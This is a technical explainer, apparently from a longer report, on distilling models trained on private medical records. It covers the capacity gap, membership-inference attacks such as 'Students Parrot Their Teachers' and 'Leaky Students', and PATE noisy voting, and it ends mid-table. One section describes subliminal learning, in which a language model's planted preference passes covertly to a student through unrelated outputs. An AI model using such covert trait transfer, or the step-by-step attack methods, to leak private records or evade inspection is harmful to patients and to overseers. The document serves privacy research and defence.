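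The student was a ResNet-50, which needs about a tenth of its teacher's computation. On a set of flower photos, its accuracy was 77.5% after 1,000 passes through the training data, 92.8% after 10,000 and 96.9% after a million, compared with 97.8% for the teacher. On ImageNet it reached 82.3% after 9,600 passes, compared with the teacher's 83.0%. When the teacher labelled each ImageNet picture only once, the student's accuracy peaked at 78.1% and then fell to 77.0%.

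These accuracies do not contradict Stanton and colleagues' findings on agreement. On the flowers, the student misclassifies 3.1% of images and the teacher 2.2%, so they disagree on at most 5.3%. On ImageNet, the error rates are 17.7% and 17.0%, so they could disagree on between 0.7% and 34.7% of images.

The method also requires many labels. The flower dataset has only 1,020 training images, so a million passes produce about a billion altered images, each with its own label from the teacher. In mimic learning, each label comes from a model trained on private records. Text also has no obvious equivalent of cropping an image. A better optimizer can shorten training. One called Shampoo needed 1,200 passes to reach the accuracy that the standard optimizer reached in 4,800.

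Both studies date from 2021 and mainly concern image classifiers. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later measured agreement between teachers and students of the same design. Agreement never reached 100%, but on small datasets the students that agreed most with their teachers also gained most from distillation. An owner with few public inputs therefore has more reason to aim for a close copy.

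### When a stronger teacher is worse

A better teacher sometimes produces a worse student, an effect known as the *capacity gap*. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) found that larger models often did not make better teachers, because small students could not mimic them. Stopping the teacher's training early helped, but distilling in several steps did not.

If a teacher is wrong on 10% of reports and a small student disagrees with it on 3%, the student is wrong on at most 13%. A stronger teacher might be wrong on only 8%, but if its answers follow more complicated rules and the student disagrees with it on 7%, the limit on the student's error rises to 15%.

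Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the effect in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. As in mimic learning, the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on text that the teacher had not trained on. The researchers varied the student's size and amount of data while keeping the teacher fixed, then did the reverse, and finally varied both. They measured each model's loss on new text, which is lower when the model gives the true next token a higher probability. The student's loss L_S fitted this relation to within about 1%:

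L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · K, with K = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other symbols are positive constants estimated from the experiments. Everything after L_T measures how much higher the student's loss is than the teacher's, and K shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text.

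The capacity gap is easiest to see when the teacher is much stronger than the student. The part in square brackets is then close to 1, which leaves

L_S ≈ L_T + K / L_T^(c₀).

Improving the teacher lowers the first term but raises the second. For a small improvement, the second term rises c₀K / L_T^(1+c₀) times as much as the first falls. Once that ratio exceeds 1, a better teacher makes the student worse. A larger student or more text reduces K, so the student can benefit from a stronger teacher.

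Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training always matches distillation given enough data or computation. Distillation is more efficient only below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. This seems to conflict with *Knowledge distillation*, in which students kept improving long after networks trained on the true labels had begun to overfit. The likely reason is that those networks were trained on the same pictures thousands of times, while most of the language models were trained on new text throughout.

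In mimic learning, the choice of teacher matters more than the compute comparison, because the owner needs a teacher anyway and cannot train the student on the private records. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, confirm this for text like the training data, but not for other text or for question-answering benchmarks. They gave a student with 1.7 billion parameters three teachers, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The teacher of the same size improved the student's benchmark scores by 4.3% on average, one with 3.8 billion parameters by 3.5%, and one with 8 billion by 2.8%. When the largest teacher had been trained on only 30 billion tokens, it improved the scores by 4.3%.

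Lu and Liu found that teachers weaker than the student could help too, if the student also learned from the true next words. A language model can get those words from public text, but a student that classifies scan reports would need true answers that public text does not supply.

Researchers have also found a capacity gap in students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) questions whether the usual tests show how much the gap matters in practice. An owner can find out whether it matters for a particular task by training a trial student from each candidate teacher. Keeping the student as large as its teacher, as Kehl and colleagues did, avoids the most obvious mismatch.

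### Starting weights and subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire traits from its teacher through apparently unrelated data, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the typical experiment. Researchers instruct a language model to be obsessed with cats, then have it write number sequences that never mention them. A second copy of the original model trains on those numbers and sometimes starts naming the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models that started from different weights.

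They also proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are (as summarised by Chauhan and Shah, 2026, in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*).

A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let u be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. For a given input, let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs, so the teacher's outputs have shifted by about Ju. The student still has the original weights. It takes one gradient step of size s to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, which changes its weights by

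v = s · JᵀJu.

The overlap between the two changes is

u · v = s · ‖Ju‖² ≥ 0,

so the student never moves away from the teacher. If u was itself a gradient step, v also reduces the teacher's original training loss or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged. This happens even though the student has never seen the data behind that loss. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to u, and the argument fails.

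Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a classifier of handwritten digits:

1. They gave a network ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning.
2. They trained a teacher on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The extra outputs changed too, because they depend on the same inner layers.
3. They started a student from the teacher's original weights and trained it on images of random noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs.
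4. They tested the student's digit outputs, which had received no training, on real digits.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student classified more than half of the digits correctly, whereas guessing would give 10%. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* and got an average accuracy of 55.3%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

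The theorem covers only one small step, so Kitkana and Arora examined all of training. On 78% of steps, a small part of the student's update also pointed towards better digit classification. When they removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

Chauhan and Shah found that the transfer stops if the teacher moves too far from the shared starting point. Raising the teacher's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced its own accuracy only from 96.2% to 94.8%, but the student's fell from 49.9% to 10.4%. Averaging the outputs of five teachers with different starting weights also reduced the student's accuracy, from 64.3% to 19.8%. Adding more extra outputs raised the student's accuracy to as much as 92.6%. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the number of outputs limits how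 much of the teacher's internal representation can pass through them.

Results for language models are more mixed. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect but finds it stronger for some traits than others and nearly absent in one of the models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect requires the teacher and student to have the same starting weights.

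More recent experiments contradict both explanations. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer without LoRA, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. With number sequences, transfer was usually much weaker between different models. In one family of small models, 97% of students that shared their teacher's base model favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase in the probability of naming it was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of students did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

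With soft labels, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Much of this transfer was probably ordinary distillation, since soft labels include the teacher's probabilities for the animals' names. In a related experiment, leaving those names out of the loss greatly reduced the effect. Tang and colleagues mostly tested small models and simple preferences. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

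None of these experiments tested whether an individual patient's record can pass from teacher to student in this way, but they show that searching the teacher's text for names and identifiers is not enough to tell what the student will learn from it. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In the smaller models, these still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect.

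The rule against starting from the teacher's weights also covers any other weights exposed to private data. For example, a student can't start from a hospital's in-house language model if that model was trained on patients' notes, even if the hospital never used it as a teacher.

Public starting weights avoid this problem, but the choice between them still matters. Dana-Farber's students started from the same public models as their teachers, and subliminal learning is usually strongest when the two share a starting point. Starting the student from a different public model may reduce the risk, though Tang and colleagues' results with soft labels suggest that some risk will remain. The student may learn about as well this way. When Stanton and colleagues gave a student its teacher's initial weights, it agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for a student with its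 own random weights. For a language model, the different public model also has to be good enough at the task.

### How to measure the match

An agreement rate measured on held-out public inputs is only an estimate, so the owner should calculate its margin of error. If the models agree on a share p of n independent inputs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

If they agree on 1,900 of 2,000 reports, the interval runs from 94.0% to 96.0%. The formula does not work when they agree on every input, because the true rate of disagreement could still be up to about 3/n. Reports on the same patient are not independent, so the owner should use one report per patient or calculate the interval by resampling whole patients.

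For rare findings, the owner should calculate agreement separately for each of the teacher's labels. If the teacher labels 10% of documents as showing progression, a student that always outputs "no" agrees with it on 90% of them but misses every case of progression. If users will rely on the probabilities, the average difference between the two models' probabilities also matters.

To compare their accuracy, the teacher and student should be tested on the same private records, because the difference then depends only on the records that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose only the teacher is right on 40 of 1,000 records and only the student is right on 25. The teacher leads by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(40 + 25)/1,000, or 0.8 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 3.1 points, so the results are consistent with equal accuracy or with the student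 being three points worse.

The owner should repeat both measurements for each important subgroup, such as patients of a particular age or with a particular cancer. Agreement is easier to measure for small groups because the owner can collect extra unlabelled inputs for them, but accuracy may remain very uncertain. If the student is right about 11 of 12 patients, its true accuracy in that group could be from about 65% to 99%. With many subgroups, a few will look unusually bad by chance, so a surprising result needs checking on new records.

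If agreement in a group is high but accuracy is low, the student is copying the teacher's mistakes, and the owner needs a better teacher for that group. If agreement is low, more public inputs from the group, longer training or a larger student may help.

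## What the student still reveals about the private data

*Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2019) uses distillation alone, without added noise, to defend against membership inference. The defence rests on the intuition that a student cannot leak a record it never saw. A teacher trained on CIFAR-100 images labelled further images of the same kind, and a student of the same design trained on those soft labels. The student was 65.3% accurate. An attacker who already knew half of the teacher's training images could guess membership correctly 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. At the same level of protection, an earlier defence produced a model that was only 33.6% accurate.

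Later researchers used stronger attacks and looked at individual records instead of averages. They found that some records are almost as exposed in the student as in the teacher.

### The teacher sets the limit

A student cannot reveal more about the private records than its teacher does. Anyone who had the teacher could label the public inputs, train a student on them and attack that student. Every attack on the student is therefore also an attack on the teacher, and the best attack on the teacher must do at least as well. This is a case of the data processing inequality from information theory. If M stands for whether a certain patient is in the private data, then

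I(M; student) ≤ I(M; labels) ≤ I(M; teacher),

where I(M; X) is the mutual information, the number of bits that X reveals about M on average.

The inequality assumes that the private records influence the student only through the teacher's labels. This assumption fails if the owner also uses those records to select the public inputs or to tune the student.

The limit can also be too high to protect anyone. Zhang and colleagues trained three teacher language models on 5,500 private records each, and the best attack on each had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. Only one bit has to reach the student to reveal whether a patient is in the data, and the labels for Dana-Farber's imaging student contained more than two million logits.

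### How labels for other inputs carry private information

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, studied whether memorised facts can pass through soft labels. They assigned random answers to random inputs, so there was no rule to discover and the teacher could only memorise. They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for some of these records and tested them on the rest.

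The simplest teacher was a logistic regression with 1,600 features, which can memorise random yes-or-no answers for about 3,100 records. The student received the teacher's logits for 80% of the records. Once the teacher had trained on about 2,000 records, those logits were enough to determine its weights, and the student gave the teacher's memorised answer for at least 99% of the records it had never seen. With somewhat fewer records, the student could still do better than chance.

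Behrens and Zdeborová got a less complete result with a larger model, GPT-2, which they trained to memorise 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each with one of 1,000 classes chosen at random. A student trained on soft labels for 80% of the sequences gave the right class for 65% of the others, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Even with soft labels for only 20% of the sequences, it was right on 21% of the others.

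These experiments concern the private answers rather than membership. In a hospital, the equivalent would be an attacker with a patient's scan report learning from the student how the hospital's annotator labelled it. The conditions strongly favoured leakage, because the teachers had memorised their data thoroughly and the students trained on part of that data. Real records also contain general patterns, which a student can learn without copying anything specific to one person. Still, the results show that a student can contain information it was never shown.

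### Attacks on distilled classifiers

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, looked for leakage in more ordinary models. Their attack estimates what difference one record makes by training many models with it and many without it:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the private records and draws many training sets from it. Half of the sets include the target record.
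2. For each set, the attacker trains a teacher, uses it to label the public inputs, and trains a student on those labels.
3. The attacker runs the target record through all these students and notes the logit each one gives to the record's true class. The scores form two bell curves, one for students whose teachers trained on the record and one for the others.
4. The attacker runs the record through the released student and compares how likely its score s is under the two curves:

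Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²).

Here N is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. Suppose the logit averages 4 when the teacher trained on the record and 3 when it didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. A logit of 3.9 is then about five times as likely if the teacher trained on the record. Both curves are necessary because an easy record gets a high logit whether or not it was in the private data.

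Jagielski and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 photos, Wikipedia text, shopping records (Purchase100) and hospital records (Texas100). They split each dataset into private records and public inputs, so the two matched closely. The CIFAR-10 split had 30,000 private photos and 14,725 public ones.

On average, distillation made the attack less successful, but it gave many records almost no protection. For 5% of records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 points on Purchase100 and 4 points on Texas100. Those figures alone would be weak evidence, since accuracy can't fall much for a record that was already hard to identify in the teacher. But records that were more exposed in the teacher also tended to be more exposed in the student, and Jagielski and colleagues report that distillation often protected the most vulnerable records only marginally.

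They then tested whether the labels for other inputs were responsible. In their best-known example, the private record is a photo of a red parrot labelled "bird". Using only the answers for ten other images, they inferred with 73% accuracy whether the parrot was in the teacher's training set. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The rest had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had changed how strongly the teacher classified them as birds.

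This indirect attack makes the same comparison for each public image and multiplies the ratios. It has to use the score for the private record's class, here "bird", whatever the public image shows. It must also use only the few images whose scores change most when the record is added, because the others contribute mainly noise. Without these two refinements, it did no better than chance. Even with them, it confidently identified few members. On CIFAR-10, it found about 0.1% of members while wrongly flagging 0.01% of non-members.

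Attacking the student worked better than attacking the labels, even though the data processing inequality means the student cannot contain private information that the labels lack. The inequality applies only to the best possible attacks, and the attack on the labels was evidently not the best. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the student interpolates between the labelled inputs during training, which makes the information easier to extract. An owner who finds nothing suspicious in the labels therefore cannot conclude that the student is safe.

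### Duplicates and planted records

Near-duplicates of private records among the public inputs increase the risk because the teacher gives a copy almost the same label as the original. Jagielski and colleagues removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10 before their main experiments. When they put the duplicates back, the indirect attack became significantly more successful on private photos that had a copy among the public inputs.

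An attacker may also be able to tamper with the private data, for example by contributing records to a shared collection. Earlier work found that planting mislabelled records can make other people's records easier to identify. Jagielski and colleagues confirmed this for teachers and found that the risk from the teacher's labels rose accordingly. Distillation neither blocked the attack nor made it worse.

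They also suggest, but did not test, an attack that requires no access to the private data. An attacker who already has the target record could plant copies of it among the public inputs for the teacher to label. This could be feasible if an owner collects public inputs from the open web.

### Average and worst-case protection

Researchers often judge an attack by the share of members it finds at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. This rate has to be low because most people are usually not in the data. Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are in a hospital's training data. An attack that finds 70% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members will flag seven members and about ten other people, so more than half of the people it flags will not be in the data.

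Even this measure can hide serious harm if it is averaged over all records. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, give the example of a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, but in a dataset of 10,000 people only 0.01% are exposed, and the average looks even better as more people are added.

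Real models also expose some records much more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 ordinary image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure the risk for each image. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. A model has to memorise such images to get them right because general patterns point to a different answer. Similar cases in hospital data might include a report with an annotation error or the record of a patient with an extremely rare cancer.

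Aerni and colleagues tested five defences, one of which closely resembles mimic learning. Its student trained only on synthetic images, which a generator produced using the teacher. By the average measure, this defence was among the most private of the five. They then added mislabelled images to the teacher's training data, to stand in for the most exposed records, and attacked only those. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 72.2% of them, which made this defence the second-worst of the five. The figure may not carry over to a fixed set of public inputs, because a generator that repeatedly queries the teacher may leak more than a single round of labelling, but the result shows that a defence can score well on average and still leave the most exposed records poorly protected.

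Another defence, SELENA, trains several teachers on overlapping parts of the private data. The student then learns each record's label only from teachers that did not train on that record. The attack identified 13.8% of isolated mislabelled images, but 52.7% of those that could have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the training data. Some of the teachers that labelled the duplicate had trained on the mislabelled image, so its wrong label still reached the student. The duplicate was present only half the time, so the attack succeeded in almost every case where it could.

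### Temperature and the form of the labels

Studies disagree about how the temperature of the soft labels affects leakage. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that raising the temperature reduced leakage. Jagielski and colleagues found a mild effect in the other direction. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their attack identified about a quarter as many members at a temperature of 0.1 as at 4, with similar model accuracy. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, higher temperatures also helped students recover answers that the teacher had memorised.

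The later results fit how temperature changes soft labels. A low temperature pushes a soft label towards a hard one, which removes most of the information in the smaller probabilities. When Behrens and Zdeborová deleted the smallest values from their soft labels, students recovered fewer memorised answers. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that the earlier study found the opposite because its high temperatures, up to 10, made the students less accurate. Less accurate students usually reveal less because they have learned less from the teacher.

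For a classifier, the data owner can probably reduce leakage by using a low temperature or hard labels, but the labels then carry less of the information that makes soft labels useful. The owner should also keep the soft labels private, because anyone who obtains them can reverse the temperature scaling.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also recommend choosing public inputs that the teacher labels confidently and that lie far from the private records, reasoning that no single private record has much influence on such labels. But such distant inputs are also the least likely to teach the student what its users need, and high average confidence doesn't show how much one unusual record influenced a particular label.

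### Membership and memorised text in language models

Zhang and colleagues attacked students produced by six methods of distilling language models. The methods differ in whether the student learns from public, teacher-written or student-written text, and in how they measure the student's distance from the teacher. The strongest attack compares the student's loss on a record with that of a public language model, so it does not require training hundreds of models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the distillation method.

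An AUROC of 0.83 is far above chance, but identifying members with few false alarms was much harder. At a 5% false-alarm rate, attackers found only 6% to 7% of members in the GPT-2 students, averaged over the attacks and methods. These averages include some weak attacks, so a capable attacker would do better.

Smaller students leaked less but were also less useful. Among the GPT-2 students, as size decreased from 774 million parameters to 124 million, the average AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.58 and performance fell from 86% to 78% of the teacher's. In the OPT family, as size decreased from 1.3 billion parameters to about 0.1 billion, the AUROC fell by 11% and performance fell from 98% to 83% of the teacher's.

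Teacher-written text was not safe either, although an owner can at least inspect it. In the OPT models, attackers found about two thirds more members at a 1% false-alarm rate with this method than with the others. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the teacher is likely to reproduce memorised private sentences in the student's training text. An owner can search that text for exact copies, but not for subtler traces.

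They also tested whether students could reproduce private text word for word. For 11.35% of the records they examined, the student reproduced exactly as many of the 32 tested tokens as the teacher did. Some of that text may have been predictable, so the figure does not show how much the student got from its teacher. Verbatim copying is also a poor guide to membership, since membership inference worked best on tasks such as creative writing and brainstorming, while classification and questions about a supplied passage had the most memorised text.

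All of these records came from one collection of 15,000 instructions and answers that employees of one company wrote over about two months. Zhang and colleagues divided the training records at random between teacher and student and checked for overlaps. The teacher's records were therefore very similar to the student's, which probably made it easier for information to pass from teacher to student than if the two sets had been documents from different hospitals.

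In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared how much text a student memorises with how much a model of the same size memorises when trained directly. They trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web texts, then trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters on the same texts. The student learned from the teacher's soft labels, and the other model learned directly from the texts. A text counted as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the texts, the directly trained model 0.17% and the student 0.07%.

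Nearly all the texts that the student had memorised were easy ones that the teacher and the directly trained model had memorised too. The student had memorised only 18 of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised and the directly trained model had not. The number rose to 50 when a student learned from text that the teacher had written.

In one respect, this was a harder test than mimic learning, because the student trained on the same texts that it might reproduce. Borkar and colleagues also removed all 706 texts that the student had memorised and trained a new student with the same teacher. The new student memorised only four texts, none of them among the 706. This is good evidence that students rarely reproduce long passages that only their teachers trained on.

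Borkar and colleagues also found less memorisation at higher temperatures, whereas Jagielski and colleagues found more leakage. The two studies measured different things. A higher temperature lowers the probability of the next word needed for a verbatim copy, but it also makes the other probabilities more visible, and these can still reveal membership.

### When the teacher reads a confidential answer

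A newer form of on-policy distillation gives the teacher information that the student never receives. For example, a hospital might give the student a case description and ask for a diagnosis, while the teacher also sees a specialist's confidential notes. As in other on-policy training, the teacher guides the student's own responses, and the student is not trained to reproduce the notes.

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, tested whether an attacker who has both a question and its confidential answer can tell that they were used in training. Their attack works as follows:

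1. The attacker trains eight reference students on similar data without the record.
2. The attacker gives the released student the question and answer and has it write eight responses.
3. For each token in those responses, the attacker calculates d, the log probability under the released student minus the highest log probability under any reference student.
4. The score for the record is the average of max(d, 0) − 0.04 · max(−d, 0).

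If the released student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the best reference student gives it 0.5, d is 0.18 and counts in full. If the released student gives it 0.3, d is −0.51 and contributes −0.02. This small penalty corrects for records on which all the models vary a lot, since one of them will sometimes give a token the highest probability by chance. In one experiment, only 7% of tokens had a positive d, so a plain average over all tokens would have obscured the signal.

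Lu and colleagues attacked fifteen student models in mathematics, medical questions and programming. Their attack reached a mean AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each student. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it found between 21% and 74% of members. Most of the improvement came from examining the student's responses instead of its loss on the confidential answer. When applied to the same responses, the best of the earlier attacks reached a mean AUROC of 0.826.

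Hiding the student's probabilities did not stop the attack. A version that used only the student's output words had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.85, although it needed thousands of queries for each record.

Lu and colleagues tried two defences on one student, Qwen3-1.7B. LoRA trains only small add-on matrices. DP-LoRA also limits each record's influence on training and adds noise, with a nominal ε of about 8. The table shows each student's gain over its starting model in percentage points, followed by the attack's AUROC.

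| Training method | Mathematics | Medical questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | +5.00; 0.92 | +3.98; 0.97 | +0.57; 0.85 |
| LoRA | +2.50; 0.65 | +2.46; 0.79 | +0.14; 0.66 |
| DP-LoRA | +1.67; 0.49 | +0.04; 0.50 | +0.07; 0.51 |

LoRA reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. DP-LoRA reduced the attack's success to chance, but it also removed almost all of the benefit of training on medical questions. Its remaining gain in mathematics, four more correct answers in 240 attempts at 30 problems, is too small to rely on.

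These results do not measure the leakage from ordinary mimic learning, in which a teacher trained on the private records labels unrelated inputs for the student. Lu and colleagues' students trained on the private questions themselves, with feedback shaped by the confidential answers. The mathematics students also trained on only 512 problems, about eight times each, which encourages memorisation. Memorisation from this repetition cannot fully explain the leakage, because the mean AUROC was still 0.87 for the medical students, which trained on 16,384 questions.

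The study is a warning for owners who plan to put confidential records in a general language model's prompt and train a student on its responses. The student can reveal which records were in the prompt, even if the teacher's weights contain nothing private.

### Weak attacks and well-informed attackers

Some studies find little leakage because their attacks are weak. In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) compared 12 pairs of language models using three simple attacks and found no consistent difference between teachers and students. For Llama 3.1 8B and its students, every attack had an accuracy between 49% and 52%. Because the attacks failed even on the teacher, these results cannot show whether distillation protects the people whose data was used.

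Other results in the same study are hard to interpret. One attack on the language model BERT was right only 10% of the time, so an attacker who reversed every guess would have been right 90% of the time. The members and non-members in that test also came from different sources, so an attack may have detected the source instead of membership. Cui and colleagues count the teacher's training data as the student's too, which blurs the separation that mimic learning depends on. Dana-Farber's own attack is uninformative because its student had failed to learn.

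The most successful attacks depend on the attacker knowing a great deal. Jagielski and colleagues' main attack requires the complete target record with its true label, similar labelled data, the public inputs and the training method. Lu and colleagues' attack also requires the teacher, which the owner keeps private in mimic learning.

Attacks can still work when the attacker lacks some of this knowledge. Jagielski and colleagues found that an attack calibrated only on imitation teachers, without the public inputs or any imitation students, also worked on the released student. When Lu and colleagues trained their reference students on a different collection of mathematics problems, the AUROC fell from 0.83–0.93 to 0.72–0.88. In one experiment, leaving the confidential answer out of the prompt reduced the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.88.

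The amount of computation an attack needs depends mainly on the size of the models. Jagielski and colleagues trained fewer than 30,000 small image classifiers for all their CIFAR-10 results. This took less than a week's worth of computation on one graphics processor, which they split between four. Repeating the procedure a hundred times with models the size of Dana-Farber's would take far more computation, but an attacker could limit the attack to a few people of interest.

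Much of the necessary information is available for Dana-Farber's student models. Kehl and colleagues described their training method and keyword filter, and anyone who qualifies to download the models can also apply for the MIMIC documents. Thousands of similar cancer reports with labels in the same format would be the hardest to obtain. A member of the public is unlikely to have them, but another cancer centre might, and general language models can now produce many of the labels.

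## Adding a provable guarantee with many teachers and noisy votes

Even if every attack tried on a student fails, a better one may succeed later. Differential privacy protects against attacks nobody has invented yet, because it limits how much any single record can change what the owner releases. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) applies that limit to mimic learning by replacing the single teacher with a large group of teachers that vote.

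### How voting limits the influence of one record

Papernot and colleagues designed PATE to work with any kind of model. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Split the private records into n parts that do not overlap. To protect whole patients, put all of a patient's records in the same part.
2. Train one teacher on each part in the ordinary way.
3. Show a public input to every teacher and count the votes n_j for each class j.
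4. Add random noise to each count and release only the class with the highest noisy count. The counts stay secret.
5. Repeat this for a fixed number of public inputs, then train the student on the released labels.

Each record belongs to one part, so it can affect only one teacher. That teacher may have memorised the record and may change completely if the record is removed, but it still has only one vote on each input. If that vote moves from one class to another, one count falls by 1, another rises by 1, and the other counts stay the same.

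Without noise, that single vote could still change the result when the top counts are close. Papernot and colleagues therefore add Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to each class's vote count. For any fixed noise on the other counts, class j wins if its own noise exceeds some threshold. Changing one record moves that threshold by at most 2, because j's count and the best rival's count each move by at most 1. With Laplace noise, a shift of 2 changes the probability of exceeding the threshold by a factor of at most e^(2γ). Each released label therefore has ε = 2γ and δ = 0.

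A larger γ means less noise and weaker privacy. The paper wrongly states at one point that a large γ gives a strong guarantee, but its later analysis correctly links a smaller γ to a lower privacy loss. The paper also gives the ε of one label as 0.05 when γ = 0.05, although its theorem gives 0.1.

### A vote of 200 to 50

Suppose a hospital has 250 teachers and uses noise of scale 20, so γ = 0.05. Shown a scan report, 200 teachers vote for "growing", 50 for "stable" and none for "shrinking". According to a lemma in the paper, a rival that trails by Δ votes overtakes the leader with probability

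(2 + γΔ) / (4e^(γΔ)).

"Stable" trails by 150 votes, so γΔ = 7.5 and the probability is 9.5/7,232, or about 0.13%. "Shrinking" trails by 200 votes, so its probability is about 0.01%. The released label is therefore "growing" more than 99.8% of the time.

Suppose that removing one patient's records changes one teacher's vote, making the count 199 to 51. The probability that "stable" overtakes "growing" rises from 0.131% to 0.144%. The label is almost certainly "growing" either way, so an attacker who sees it learns almost nothing about the patient.

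When the teachers vote 126 to 124, the guarantee of ε = 0.1 still holds, but the noise makes the trailing class win 47.5% of the time, so the label is nearly random.

### Adding up the cost of many labels

A student needs more than one label, and each one reveals a little more. In the worst case the costs simply add up, so 100 labels at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10. If the owner accepts a small δ, a standard result gives a lower total for T labels:

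ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ)).

With T = 100, γ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 1.00 + 4.80 = 5.80. For 1,000 labels and δ = 10⁻⁶, it is 26.6.

This calculation charges a vote of 200 to 50 as much as a vote of 126 to 124. Papernot and colleagues get a much lower figure by taking the strength of the consensus into account. For each label, they consider the privacy loss c, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the label's probability with a certain record and its probability without it. They then bound the quantity

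α(l) = ln E[e^(l·c)]

for several positive values of l. The bounds for separate labels add up, and each l gives a valid guarantee:

ε = [total α(l) + ln(1/δ)] / l.

The owner can use whichever l gives the smallest ε. If the leading class loses with probability at most q, and q is not too large, then

α(l) ≤ ln[(1 − q) · ((1 − q)/(1 − e^(2γ)q))^l + q · e^(2γl)].

This bound approaches zero as q does. In the vote of 200 to 50, q is about 0.00145, and the bound at l = 8 is 0.003, compared with 0.36 if the owner ignores the consensus. A hundred votes like this one would have a total ε of about 1.48. In the paper's experiment with handwritten digits, 100 labels had an ε of 2.04, compared with 5.80 by the simple calculation.

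The paper's analysis uses values of l only up to 8, so with δ = 10⁻⁵ the ε it gives cannot be lower than ln(100,000)/8, or 1.44. The ε for one of the paper's experiments is exactly this minimum, so the real guarantee there may be stronger.

### When the privacy cost is itself private

Publishing the lower ε can reveal something about the private records, because that value depends on how strongly the teachers agreed, which depends on those records. Papernot and colleagues describe a way to add noise to ε before publication, but the figures in their paper do not include that noise. They estimate that its scale would be below 0.5 for the digits and below 1.0 for a set of house numbers.

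In later work, they found that publishing a protected estimate raises ε by less than 50%, so an ε of 2 would become at most about 3. The simple calculation avoids this problem because it uses only γ, δ and the number of labels. The owner can also do it before the teachers vote, whereas the lower figure is available only afterwards.

### The original results

Papernot and colleagues tested PATE on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained 250 teachers for each dataset and used noise of scale 20. The table gives the accuracy at each stage.

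| Model | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
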